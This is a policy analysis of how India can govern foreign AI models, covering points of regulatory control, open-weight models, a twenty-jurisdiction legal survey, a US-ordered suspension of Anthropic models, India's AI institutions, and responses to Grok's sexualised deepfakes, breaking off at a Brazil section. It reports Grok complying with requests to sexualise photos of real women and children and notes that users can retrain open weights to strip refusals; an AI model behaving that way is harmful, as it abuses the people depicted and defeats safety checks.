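| Point of control | What the state can demand | Whom it can punish | How people avoid the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Information about the training, as a condition of doing business in India | Nobody, if the developer has no staff or assets in India | The developer refuses or stays out of India |
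| Model release | Test results, or notice before the model goes on sale in India | A developer that does business in India | Indians sign up for the foreign version |
| Cloud or app access | Removal from app stores, or a block on the service | App stores, cloud companies and internet providers | Users disguise their location or find the model inside another product |
| Local subsidiary | A named officer, replies to notices, accident reports | The subsidiary and its managers | The developer closes the office, or the office says it does not control the model |
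| Deployer | Registration, records, human checks, accident reports | The hospital | Staff use personal accounts that the hospital does not know about |
| Regulated sector | Conditions on how licensed firms use models | Banks and insurers, up to loss of their licence | A licensed firm passes the work to an unlicensed contractor |
| Public procurement | Tests, audits and documents before a contract | The supplier, through lost payments and contracts | The supplier sells only to private customers |
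| Payment | A stop on payments to a banned service | Banks and card companies | Users choose free versions or pay with foreign cards |

The state has the least power over training, when the developer makes the decisions that matter most for safety. By the time a model reaches India, the developer has already chosen its data and trained it to refuse some requests. India can block the model, but it cannot send an inspector to observe the training of the next one.

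Blocking is the least precise of these tools. It works fairly well against a developer's own app, but it may miss the same model inside a records system that a hospital bought without knowing who developed the model. A block also cuts off every lawful user. A ban on payments would harm lawful users too, and it might fail in court, as the central bank's cryptocurrency order did.

A local office gives officials somebody to send a notice to. India already requires large platforms to appoint a resident compliance officer, and it could extend that duty to AI developers with many Indian users. Applying the duty only to companies that already had an office would give them a reason to close it, so the number of users or the amount of sales in India would be a better test.

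Regulators of banks and other licensed firms have much more power, because those firms cannot leave. The AI guidance of the United Arab Emirates' central bank is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Japan uses government purchasing in a similar way. Suppliers of generative AI to its ministries must pass tests before release and again after a major update. A contract can also require a foreign developer to hand over documents that no Indian official could otherwise compel it to produce.

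Financial regulation and government purchasing rules both leave gaps. A financial regulator has no power over hospitals, and it may ask banks to report fraud, data leaks and service failures but not bad advice from a model. Purchasing rules do not bind a company that sells nothing to the government.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. People can then use the model without anyone abroad providing a service, opening an office or receiving a payment. A state can try to block the download page, but people will share copies elsewhere.

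The state can still control deployers, regulated sectors and public procurement. A hospital is responsible for its use of an open-weight model just as it would be for any other. The largest models need expensive computers, which many deployers will rent from a cloud company that the state may be able to regulate. The state cannot act against a private individual running a smaller model at home until he commits a crime with it.

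Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so the developer's safety tests don't reliably show how the altered version behaves. A sensible rule would make whoever alters a model responsible for retesting it.

According to interface, a European technology think tank, even the EU's code of practice exempts open-source models from the basic transparency duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. Where the duties apply, an order to withdraw a model would not delete the copies people already have.

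Open weights have advantages for a regulator with few staff. The regulator can test a model without asking the developer for access, and a second laboratory can repeat the test on the same version. The developer's government also cannot switch off a copy already running in Pune.

### Should importing states try to bind developers?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht argues that they should not. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He addresses the essay to people who work on AI safety, many of whom hope that laws outside the United States and China can make frontier developers more careful.

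Leicht thinks a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome will ask the US government for help, and that other governments fear American retaliation. His main example is the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement the EU has delayed several times. He accepts that Europe's earlier privacy law changed how foreign companies behaved, but he thinks it succeeded because officials built it up before politicians paid much attention, and that AI is now too prominent for that. He also argues that when a country spends its limited influence on frontier rules, most of the benefit goes to other countries.

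He would rather these states defend themselves against criminals and terrorists who use AI, protect their workers, and use the technology well. A country whose jobs go to foreign AI systems cannot easily tax the companies that profit. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that such states can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

The argument is persuasive about rules that would force a developer to change its model, since India would struggle to impose such rules if the EU, with its much richer market, is having trouble. It is less persuasive about requests for documents the developer has already written. Leicht expects resistance when a rule becomes burdensome, and sending India a copy of a report takes almost no effort.

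Rules for deployers also cannot prevent every harm. A hospital can have a doctor check each summary a model writes, but it cannot stop the same model from helping a stranger write malicious software. Leicht proposes spending more on defence against such misuse, which India would have to pay for whether or not it also regulated developers.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues set out to test this kind of argument against the rules that governments outside the United States and China have written. They chose 19 countries and territories without a frontier developer, including India, Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, and added the EU as the twentieth. They wanted a spread of regions and languages the team could mostly read. Indonesia is not in the sample.

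Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 the researchers searched official sources in each place for rules on general-purpose AI. They looked for four things:

- duties to assess large-scale risks
- duties to test models or check claims about them
- bans, and arrangements for noticing breaches of them
- duties to report serious incidents

They recorded each relevant section of a document as one provision, noting whom it addressed and whether it was legally binding. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded that too. Experts on each jurisdiction then checked the results.

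The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them (22%) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions. India had 20 provisions, one of them binding.

Most of the 144 public bodies that the documents named were existing institutions given a new task, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. Eleven jurisdictions had set up a body to evaluate models, but only the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, could act on what it found. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit but cannot make companies change them.

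The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six were binding, and 90 allowed or required an organisation to assess itself. According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but the detailed findings also include Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law, which covers both developers and businesses that use their models. So at most two of the twenty jurisdictions had such a duty.

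Reporting duties were weaker still. The researchers found 27 provisions on serious incidents, but only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The other 24 lack one or both, so companies have little reason to fear breaking them.

The study supports Leicht on what governments have done, since most of these states already direct their rules at deployers, government buyers, platforms and supervised firms. The study cannot show whether this was the right choice, because hardly any of these states tried to bind developers and failed. The rules for deployers are also mostly advisory, so these states have not fully used the power Leicht thinks they have.

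The 22% figure is not a global estimate, because the researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately. Each section counts as one provision, regardless of its length or what it requires. The categories come partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete. The researchers also left out court rulings, defence and national security, and most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. A fraud or medical negligence law may restrict a deployer more than anything in the dataset.

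The study also covers what documents require, not whether people comply. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order. In Chile, chatbots on shopping sites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency only recommended it. In India, by contrast, drug companies have ignored binding rules for decades. The same written rule could therefore achieve much more in Japan than in India.

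### Do EU rules protect people elsewhere?

An importing state might get some protection from European law without passing its own. The "Brussels effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond Europe, either because other governments copy them or because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere.

Few governments have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the standout and found only two other countries, Canada and Brazil, drafting similar frameworks. By July 2026, Schwab and colleagues had also identified demanding bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, but none of these three countries had passed its bill, and nor had Brazil. *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, suggests that rivalry over AI has pushed the EU itself towards promoting the technology. Crum (2025), in *Brussels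 effect or experimentalism*, thinks the Act's influence abroad looks more like governments learning from one another's experiments than Europe exporting its law.

The effect on companies is harder to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected the effect to be particularly likely among large American technology companies with systems that the Act calls high-risk. Schwab and colleagues summarise a more recent dispute over how much it costs a developer to treat each market differently. Iradukunda, who writes on AI safety in poorer countries, argues that companies that sign the EU's code of practice will follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market would be expensive. Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard, replies that a company can sell the same model everywhere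 and prepare full paperwork only for Europe. He makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model.

These positions differ less than they seem to. If European rules lead a developer to train a model more carefully, the hospital in Pune also gets the safer model, but it gains no right to see the test report or be told about an accident. Developers can also put filters around a model to block dangerous requests, and they could make those filters stricter in one country than in another without retraining the model.

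European law also has to work in Europe first. From 2 August 2026, the EU could demand information, examine models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may shape what the world expects of developers. But the code is voluntary, and according to Iradukunda, the AI Office has too few staff for its work.

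Governments may disagree about which models are dangerous. The EU presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other tests. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest duties but not Korea's. An importing state that adopted either threshold would be relying on another government's judgment about risk before it had read any reports.

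### Relying on foreign evaluations

India accepts some foreign drug approvals in place of a local trial. AI models rarely have such approvals, but developers and foreign governments produce a good deal of evidence about the models that an importing state could request.

| Document | Who does the testing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System card, which a developer publishes with a new model | Mostly the developer | The developer chooses what to include |
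| Model report for the European AI Office | Mostly the developer | Only signatories of the EU code have to follow its format |
| Evaluation by a government institute | Government staff | Companies may choose which models to submit |
| Outside evaluation, for example by the research group METR | Independent specialists | Evaluators may get only days with the model |
| Incident report to a foreign regulator | Nobody; it describes a real failure | It may leave out harm in other countries |

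Some of this information is already public, because California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and reports on their models. For the rest, the simplest rule would require a developer that sells to the Indian government or to regulated firms to send India a copy of whatever it gives a foreign regulator. If the developer had no office in India, a regulated customer such as a bank could require the documents in its contract.

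The documents would be far more useful in a common format. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes that each evaluation summary state which version the testers used, how much access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, what statistical tests they applied and which hazards they covered. An official in another country could then decide whether the evidence was good enough without repeating the work. He also notes that qualified evaluators are scarce and that agreed methods lag behind the technology. He lists Kenya, but not India, Brazil or Indonesia, as a member of the international network working on those methods.

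Foreign testers have little reason to study Indian conditions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Bengali. It may also misinterpret a patient who mixes Hindi and English, or give advice that assumes a clinic is nearby. A general safety test also doesn't cover what a hospital does with the model, such as connecting it to old records full of local abbreviations.

The importing state could fill some of these gaps with little work by testing only what the foreign report left out. Suppose officials put 300 dangerous requests to a model in one language and it refuses them all. If it answered 1% of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and 300 requests in each would produce 6,600 answers. At 100 answers a day, grading them would take 66 person-days,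 split among people who together read all 22 languages. The result would hold only for similar requests and for that version of the model.

Reliance can also work in the other direction. Iradukunda suggests that states without power over a developer keep their own record of serious incidents and share it with the European AI Office, which can demand changes to a model or restrict it in Europe. An Indian complaint might then lead to a fix that India could not have ordered. But European officials would decide which complaints mattered.

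### When the supplier or its government cuts off access

An importing state may also lose access to a model that its hospitals and banks depend on. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, partly for defensive cybersecurity work. In May, Leicht warned on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that access to frontier AI would soon be "scarce and selective".

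The US government imposed the next restriction on 12 June, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to make sure it complied, although the order did not require a general shutdown.

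*Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that access returned in less than two weeks for more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, while everyone else waited longer. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In exchange, Anthropic promised to search its models for security weaknesses and fix them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the US government about malicious use. It also added a filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

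An Indian firm that had built a service on Fable 5 lost access to the model for almost three weeks without having broken any rule, and no Indian authority could have restored it. The settlement also gave the US government information that would be useful in other countries. Anthropic's promise would require it to tell Washington if criminals used the model to attack an Indian bank. India could ask for the same reports about attacks on its own institutions.

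The shutdown is also relevant to the Brussels effect, because an order about some users briefly changed the product for all of them. Companies can usually tell which country a customer is in, but few check nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks. If companies introduce these checks, the next order could exclude foreigners more precisely, and American customers would have less reason to complain.

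The US government was also seeking earlier access for itself. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes an executive order from the start of June that asks developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release. The arrangement is voluntary, but a developer has good reason to cooperate with a government that can stop its exports. In July, India's top IT official, S. Krishnan, pointed out in IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) that the US, the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to frontier models.

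Importing states can reduce the risk in several ways, though each has drawbacks. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one of the two powers, pooling efforts with other countries, or using AI from several countries. Leicht favours building frontier models jointly, which he estimates would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed, who interviewed him. The group would still depend on foreign suppliers until its models were ready.

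Regulators could take a more modest step much sooner by requiring hospitals, banks and payment systems to keep a fallback for any essential task that depends on a foreign model, and to practise switching to it. A second American supplier would help if the first had a technical failure or withdrew its model, but one US order could stop both. An open-weight model running on a computer in India would keep working after such an order, even if it did the job less well. For some tasks, the best fallback is staff who still know how to do the work.

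The risk of losing access also limits what an importing state can demand. A developer that earns little in India may leave rather than meet an expensive demand, and Indian deployers would suffer more than the developer. India can ask for more when it buys in large quantities, when rival models are nearly as good, or when other countries make the same request.

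## India's AI rules and the bodies that enforce them

As of December 2026, India has no AI act and no AI regulator. Officials govern AI with voluntary guidelines, a few binding laws that Parliament passed mainly for other purposes, and the powers of existing regulators. Most of the binding rules deal with online content, personal data or licensed industries, and few require anyone to check whether a model works.

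| Instrument | Legal force | Main duty | Who enforces it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Voluntary | Publish safety information and handle complaints | Nobody | Firms can ignore them |
| Intermediary rules, as amended in February 2026 | Binding on platforms | Label synthetic content and remove flagged items within three hours | MeitY, other officials and the courts | They do not cover decisions about people |
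| Data protection act, 2023 | Binding, with most duties starting in 2027 | Keep personal data secure and accurate | Data Protection Board | It can fine companies but not compensate victims |
| Cyber incident rules | Binding | Report incidents within six hours | CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team | They cover security failures, not bad advice |
| Central bank's lending rules | Binding on lenders | Give reasons for refusals and handle complaints | RBI | They do not let a borrower challenge a model |
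| Securities rules | Binding on licensed firms | Take responsibility for AI tools | Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | They stop at the securities industry |
| Medical device rules | Binding | Get a licence before selling diagnostic software | CDSCO and the states | Many inspector posts are vacant |

### The voluntary guidelines

MeitY appointed a committee in July 2025 to write the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests, give people a way to complain, and adopt voluntary standards. It advised regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", and one of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

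A company that ignores the guidelines breaks no law. At most, it misses out on the rewards the committee proposed for companies that follow them, such as official certification and technical help. The government would need a law or a regulator's rule to impose the committee's stricter recommendations, such as those to "mandate" complaint channels and require human oversight in sensitive sectors.

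The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report accidents without fear of penalties. This would probably bring in more reports of honest mistakes, which the government needs because it has little evidence on how AI harms Indians. It would do less to uncover the accidents companies most want to hide.

The committee also favours what it calls a "techno-legal" approach, which means building a legal requirement into software. In one Indian system for sharing financial data, for example, records move only if the customer has given electronic consent. CDSCO's electronic clearance for solvent batches works similarly. This is a cheap way to enforce bright-line rules, because the software makes the check every time. It is much less useful for an open-ended standard, since no program can determine whether a bank treated a loan applicant fairly.

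### Synthetic content and personal data

The February 2026 changes to the intermediary rules are India's most specific binding rules on AI. Platforms must label synthetic content, and large ones must ask users to declare it. According to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), platforms must remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or authorised official flagging it. The 2021 rules had allowed 36 hours for unlawful material.

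Officials can easily check whether a platform has met the three-hour deadline, but it leaves the platform almost no time to decide whether a removal notice is lawful. X was already receiving about 20 government requests every three hours in early 2025. The rule should therefore get deepfakes offline faster but also lead to more mistaken removals.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers much more of the economy. Companies must protect personal data and make sure it is accurate when they use it to make a decision about someone. The government can designate large or risky data users, which must also check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights. Fines can reach ₹2.5 billion.

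The provisions that create the Data Protection Board took effect in November 2025, but companies' main duties and the Board's power to investigate breaches are not due to begin until May 2027. The government has fixed the Board's size at four members for a country of more than 1.4 billion people, so they will need to be very selective about which cases they pursue.

Critics worry about the Board's independence because the government appoints its members. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026), a critique of the whole framework, points to two safeguards in the act. The Board must "function as an independent body", and a company can appeal its orders to the existing telecom tribunal. These safeguards mostly protect companies from overreach by the Board and are less help to people whose complaints it never takes up.

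The act also lets the union government exempt its own agencies from many duties, on grounds such as state security and public order. A private hospital's use of patient data will therefore face tighter rules than an exempt agency's use of facial recognition. The act spells out the state's discretion more fully than the safeguards for citizens, which is the critique's claim about Indian law.

### What the sector regulators have done

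In August 2025, an RBI committee published a report on responsible AI in finance. MeitY's committee took its seven principles from that report. The report does not bind banks. The RBI's real power comes from older rules on lending, outsourcing and customer complaints, which apply whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The RBI also licenses banks and inspects them regularly, so they have good reason to take even its informal advice seriously.

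The RBI committee called for a "tolerant" attitude to first-time or one-off AI errors. Tolerance makes sense for a small fault that a bank finds and reports itself. It would be risky as a general policy, because a model can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and the bank could still call it a single first error.

SEBI has gone further than the RBI in writing rules specifically about AI. In 2019 it began requiring exchanges, brokers and fund managers to report the AI systems they use. In 2025 it made the firms it regulates responsible for the output of any AI tool, even one they bought from another company. The reporting duty gives SEBI a rough register of deployers, which CDSCO lacked when it failed to notice Sresan's factory. The 2025 rule also lets SEBI hold a broker in Mumbai responsible for a model instead of having to pursue its developer in California.

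CDSCO treats software that diagnoses or treats patients as a medical device, which needs a licence. As with medicines, it shares the work with the states, which license the makers of lower-risk devices. CDSCO is the most poorly staffed of the three regulators, with many inspector posts vacant. Whether its rules apply depends on what a product is for, so they clearly cover a program sold to detect tumours but may not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor asks about a scan.

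The government is also gaining leverage over AI companies as a buyer. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said in October that officials would draw up a list of approved AI companies and startups, and that only these could bid for AI projects in central and state departments. Removing a company from the list would be a quick and serious penalty. The list would also give officials another chance to favour particular companies, unless they publish the criteria for adding and removing them.

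### Two new bodies without powers over firms

The AI Safety Institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that also subsidises computing power for startups. It does research, drafts standards and tests models. MeitY's committee also wanted it to write guidance for the many companies that are unsure how existing laws apply to AI.

No statute gives the institute any power over companies. It cannot make a foreign developer hand over a model, and it cannot order a hospital to stop using one. Most countries' evaluation bodies have the same limitation. An Indian regulator could compensate by asking the institute to test a bank's lending model, for example, and then using the regulator's own powers to act on the result. Nothing obliges a regulator to ask, though, and one that lacks technical staff may not know when to.

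Sources use two names for the second body. MeitY's committee proposed an "AI Governance Group" (AIGG), and PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer from February, still used that name. The government instead created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) through an official memorandum of 13 April 2026, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). The word "Economic" reflects the group's additional work. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* explains that the government's annual Economic Survey had called for a body to align the use of AI with labour market conditions.

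AIGEG has ten members. The IT minister chairs it and his deputy is vice-chair. The others are the government's chief scientific and economic advisers, the head of its policy think tank NITI Aayog, four ministry secretaries, and a representative of the national security secretariat. A separate committee of experts advises the group.

The memorandum lists no one from industry among the group's members, and the group's only task on legislation is to study whether legal amendments are needed. The group must also coordinate policy, promote AI, plan for job losses, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". Policy Circle's commentary *AI regulation* instead describes the group as a mix of policymakers, economists, technologists and industry that will design a unified legal structure.

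The memorandum asks AIGEG to coordinate the sector regulators, but its members don't include any of those regulators, the health ministry, the home ministry or any state government, even though the states run hospitals and police forces. The group can issue guidelines on holding firms to account, but the memorandum gives it no power to fine a company or demand its records. Its members all have other demanding jobs. It may still be useful for settling disputes between ministries, which is what committees of senior officials do best.

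### From "not needed" to a delayed consultation paper

The government changed its mind about an AI law within a year. In November 2025 MeitY's committee wrote that a separate law was not needed "at this stage" because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. The government told the upper house of Parliament much the same on 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

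By July 2026 the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, was less sure that existing laws were enough. He said that new rules under those laws had dealt with the first problems, such as deepfakes, but added, "We may need to make a new law." He gave no timetable (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days, but he did not clearly promise a law. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) reports him saying that a law alone cannot regulate AI and that industry will have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations". Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports that on 23 October he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" and now called for legislation. By then he was promising the paper in the "coming weeks".

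The 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper was late and that the ministry had blamed the delay on recent progress in AI.

A month's delay does little harm. MeitY issued its March 2024 advisory in a hurry and had to replace it two weeks later, so more care this time would be welcome. But the ministry's excuse is poor, because new models will come out next month too. Without a firm deadline, the paper could be delayed much longer, as the first drone rules were. Much of an AI law does not depend on what the latest model can do. For example, a duty to tell loan applicants that software assessed them would make as much sense for a model from 2023 as for one from 2026.

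The minister's emphasis on industry is a bigger concern than the delay. Indian companies have a long record of ignoring even binding safety rules when nobody enforces them. If the consultation paper leaves most of the work to industry, it should explain who will check that companies have done it.

### Should existing regulators do the job?

India's current policy is to regulate the uses of AI through the bodies that already oversee each industry. There is a good case for this. A new regulator would need years to hire staff, build records on thousands of firms and win its first court cases, whereas the RBI can already fine a bank or restrict its business. Sector regulators also understand the harm a mistake can do in their industry. A false alarm in a fraud check and a missed tumour require different safeguards, and a general AI regulator would have to learn about both banking and medicine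 from scratch. *India's AI Policy Landscape* criticises much of the framework but approves of this part for similar reasons.

The policy works much less well where there is no strong regulator. No equivalent of the RBI oversees private companies that screen job applicants with a model, and landlords and private schools are in much the same position. Other uses exploit gaps in laws written before the technology existed. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, because some parents abort girls. MeitY's committee warned that people could get around the ban with AI models that read medical images, and it wanted the government to review the law.

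Overlapping mandates also cause trouble. Suppose a bank's chatbot leaks a customer's records and gives her false information about a loan. The leak could concern the Data Protection Board and CERT-In, the false information falls to the RBI, and MeitY writes the rules for online services. Each could reasonably wait for another to act first. As Policy Circle points out, AI systems don't stay within regulators' defined mandates. It also warns that a single central regulator would strain the state's limited capacity.

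Technical skill is scarce under either arrangement. MeitY's committee admitted that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to buy AI systems, manage their risks or oversee their use. Public agencies often must rely on what sellers tell them, because developers treat the details of their models as trade secrets. If seven regulators each tried to hire a team of model testers, they would mostly compete for the same few people.

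In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), two people from the AI industry disagree about how India should regulate AI. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator that can demand tests of high-risk and frontier AI, investigate accidents and delay a release. His company tests AI, so he has a commercial interest in compulsory tests, but he is right that foreign tests may miss problems with Indian languages, accents, caste and religion. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, points out that India mostly deploys other countries' models. He would keep the rules for models voluntary but make the rules for deployers binding in areas such as hiring, credit and insurance.

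Mangalwedhe's division fits India's position better, because the state has far more power over deployers than over foreign developers. Binding rules for deployers would also cover employers and other users who have no regulator today. Someone would still have to enforce these rules, and existing regulators can do so only in their own industries.

### A faulty credit decision

The current system should work best in finance, which has India's strongest regulators. Suppose a tailor in Nagpur applies to a bank for ₹200,000 to buy sewing machines. She has always repaid her debts, but the bank rejects her because its model handles irregular income badly.

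Her complaint could take several routes:

1. **The bank.** The RBI's rules require a bank to give its main reasons for refusing a loan in writing. "Low internal score" would probably be enough, and the letter need not mention a model. If she complains, the employee who handles it will see the same score and may have no way to question it.
2. **The credit bureau.** If the bank relied on a mistake in her credit report, she can have the report corrected and apply again. In this case the report is accurate and the fault is in the model, so a correction gets her nowhere.
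3. **The RBI's ombudsman.** She can go to the ombudsman free of charge if the bank rejects her complaint or does not answer within 30 days. The ombudsman deals with poor service but does not review a lender's commercial judgment. He could probably act if the bank had given no reason at all, but not because the reason was wrong.
4. **The Data Protection Board.** Until 2027 the Board cannot investigate. After that she could argue that the bank used inaccurate data about her. But her data were accurate and the model drew the wrong conclusion from them, so the bank would have a strong defence. Even if she won, the fine would go to the government.
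5. **The courts.** She could petition a high court if the bank is state-owned. A lawyer might cost her more than the sewing machines, and judges are generally reluctant to tell a bank whom to lend to.

Section 43A of the Information Technology Act, an older provision, lets people claim compensation from companies that are careless with sensitive data. *India's AI Policy Landscape* treats it as already repealed, but under the government's timetable the repeal takes effect only in 2027, when the main data protection duties also take effect. The section would not help the tailor anyway, because it concerns poor security and nobody stole her data.

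The AI Safety Institute and AIGEG have no process for individual complaints. Someone whose application is refused could report the refusal to the proposed incident database, if the government builds it, but doing so would not get the application reconsidered.

Her complaint therefore stops at the ombudsman today and would probably stop at the Board after 2027. Nobody has to find out at any stage whether the model was wrong. The critique similarly concludes from the statutes that Indians have no explicit right to contest a decision that software made alone, and no clear right to learn how it reached the result.

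The best argument for the present system is that the RBI could examine the model itself during an inspection, but it would need a reason to look. Bank inspectors watch losses closely, and these will eventually reveal a model that lends to people who cannot repay. They won't reveal a model that turns away good borrowers, because the bank only misses out on some profit it never knew about.

Complaints are unlikely to alert the RBI either. If the bank receives 50,000 applications a year and its model wrongly rejects 2% of them, 1,000 people are affected. If one in 50 of them complains, the bank gets 20 complaints, spread over a year and many branches. Each looks like an isolated case of disappointment, and perhaps like the one-off errors that the RBI's committee wanted to tolerate. Inspectors could find the fault by having people reassess a sample of the rejected applications, if the bank had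 kept them along with the model's scores.

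## How India, Indonesia and Brazil responded to the same AI harm

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, X users began telling it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly on X. India, Indonesia and Brazil faced this harm from the same foreign product within the same few weeks, so their responses are unusually easy to compare.

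Nobody knew the scale of the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which seemed to show minors (Dias, 2026, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*). That is roughly 190 a minute, while Brazilian officials were working from a press estimate of one a minute. The two estimates probably cover different kinds of image, but a regulator that cannot measure the rate itself relies heavily on outsiders.

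| | India | Indonesia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal step | Letter to X, 2 January 2026 | Block on Grok, 10 January | Joint recommendation, 20 January |
| Legal power | Platforms' due diligence duties | Ministry's power to block online services | Data protection, consumer and child protection law |
| Demand | Remove the images and report within 72 hours | Commit to obeying Indonesian law | Stop the images and prove it every month |
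| Company's response | An inadequate reply, then removals | A written commitment | Removals, and a denial that the local company controlled Grok |
| What followed | Officials said X had admitted its mistake | Conditional return of access after three weeks | Binding orders on 11 February, with a threat of fines |

### India's letter and Indonesia's block

MeitY acted first, writing to X's chief compliance officer for India on 2 January. India's state broadcaster, News On AIR (2026), reported that the letter accused X of failing to follow the Information Technology Act and the 2021 intermediary rules. X had to remove the unlawful images "without delay" and act against the users behind them, according to The Hitavada's *Govt directs X to remove vulgar, unlawful content*. MyInd's *Government warns X over failure to curb obscene AI-generated content* reports that the ministry also warned X it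 could lose its safe harbour.

X asked for more time and was given until 7 January. MeitY found its reply inadequate and asked for details of what X had done. By 11 January, unnamed government sources said X had accepted its mistake and would obey Indian law, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). According to Storyboard18, the sources said about 3,500 items had been blocked and more than 600 accounts deleted.

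A letter under existing rules had led to removals in nine days. This supports the argument in Policy Circle's *Grok episode* that India already had enough law to deal with Grok but did not enforce it consistently. But removing old images does not stop a model from making new ones, and the public had only anonymous officials' word that X had improved its safeguards.

The threat to withdraw X's safe harbour was also poorly suited to the case, because Grok had generated the images itself and X may never have been protected for them. X still risked losing its protection for ordinary users' posts.

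Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on Saturday 10 January without corresponding first, making Indonesia the first country to block it. The ministry called the images a "serious violation of human rights and dignity" (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Malaysia moved to ban Grok at almost the same time (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI*). Because the Indonesian ministry's stated concern was fake pornography, it could treat Grok as an online content problem without waiting for an AI law.

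A block also spared the ministry the difficult tasks of proving how the model worked and establishing which of Musk's companies controlled it.

Three weeks later the ministry began restoring access to Grok, after X Corp, the American company that runs X, committed in writing to comply with Indonesian law. The promised measures included stronger technical protections and restrictions on some features (Marketech APAC, 2026). Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, said the commitment was "not the end of the monitoring process". The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) describes the return as conditional and under "strict supervision". The promises are too general for an outsider to check, since "stronger" protection could mean a filter that stops nearly all sexualised images or one that stops half of them.

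### Brazil tests the product

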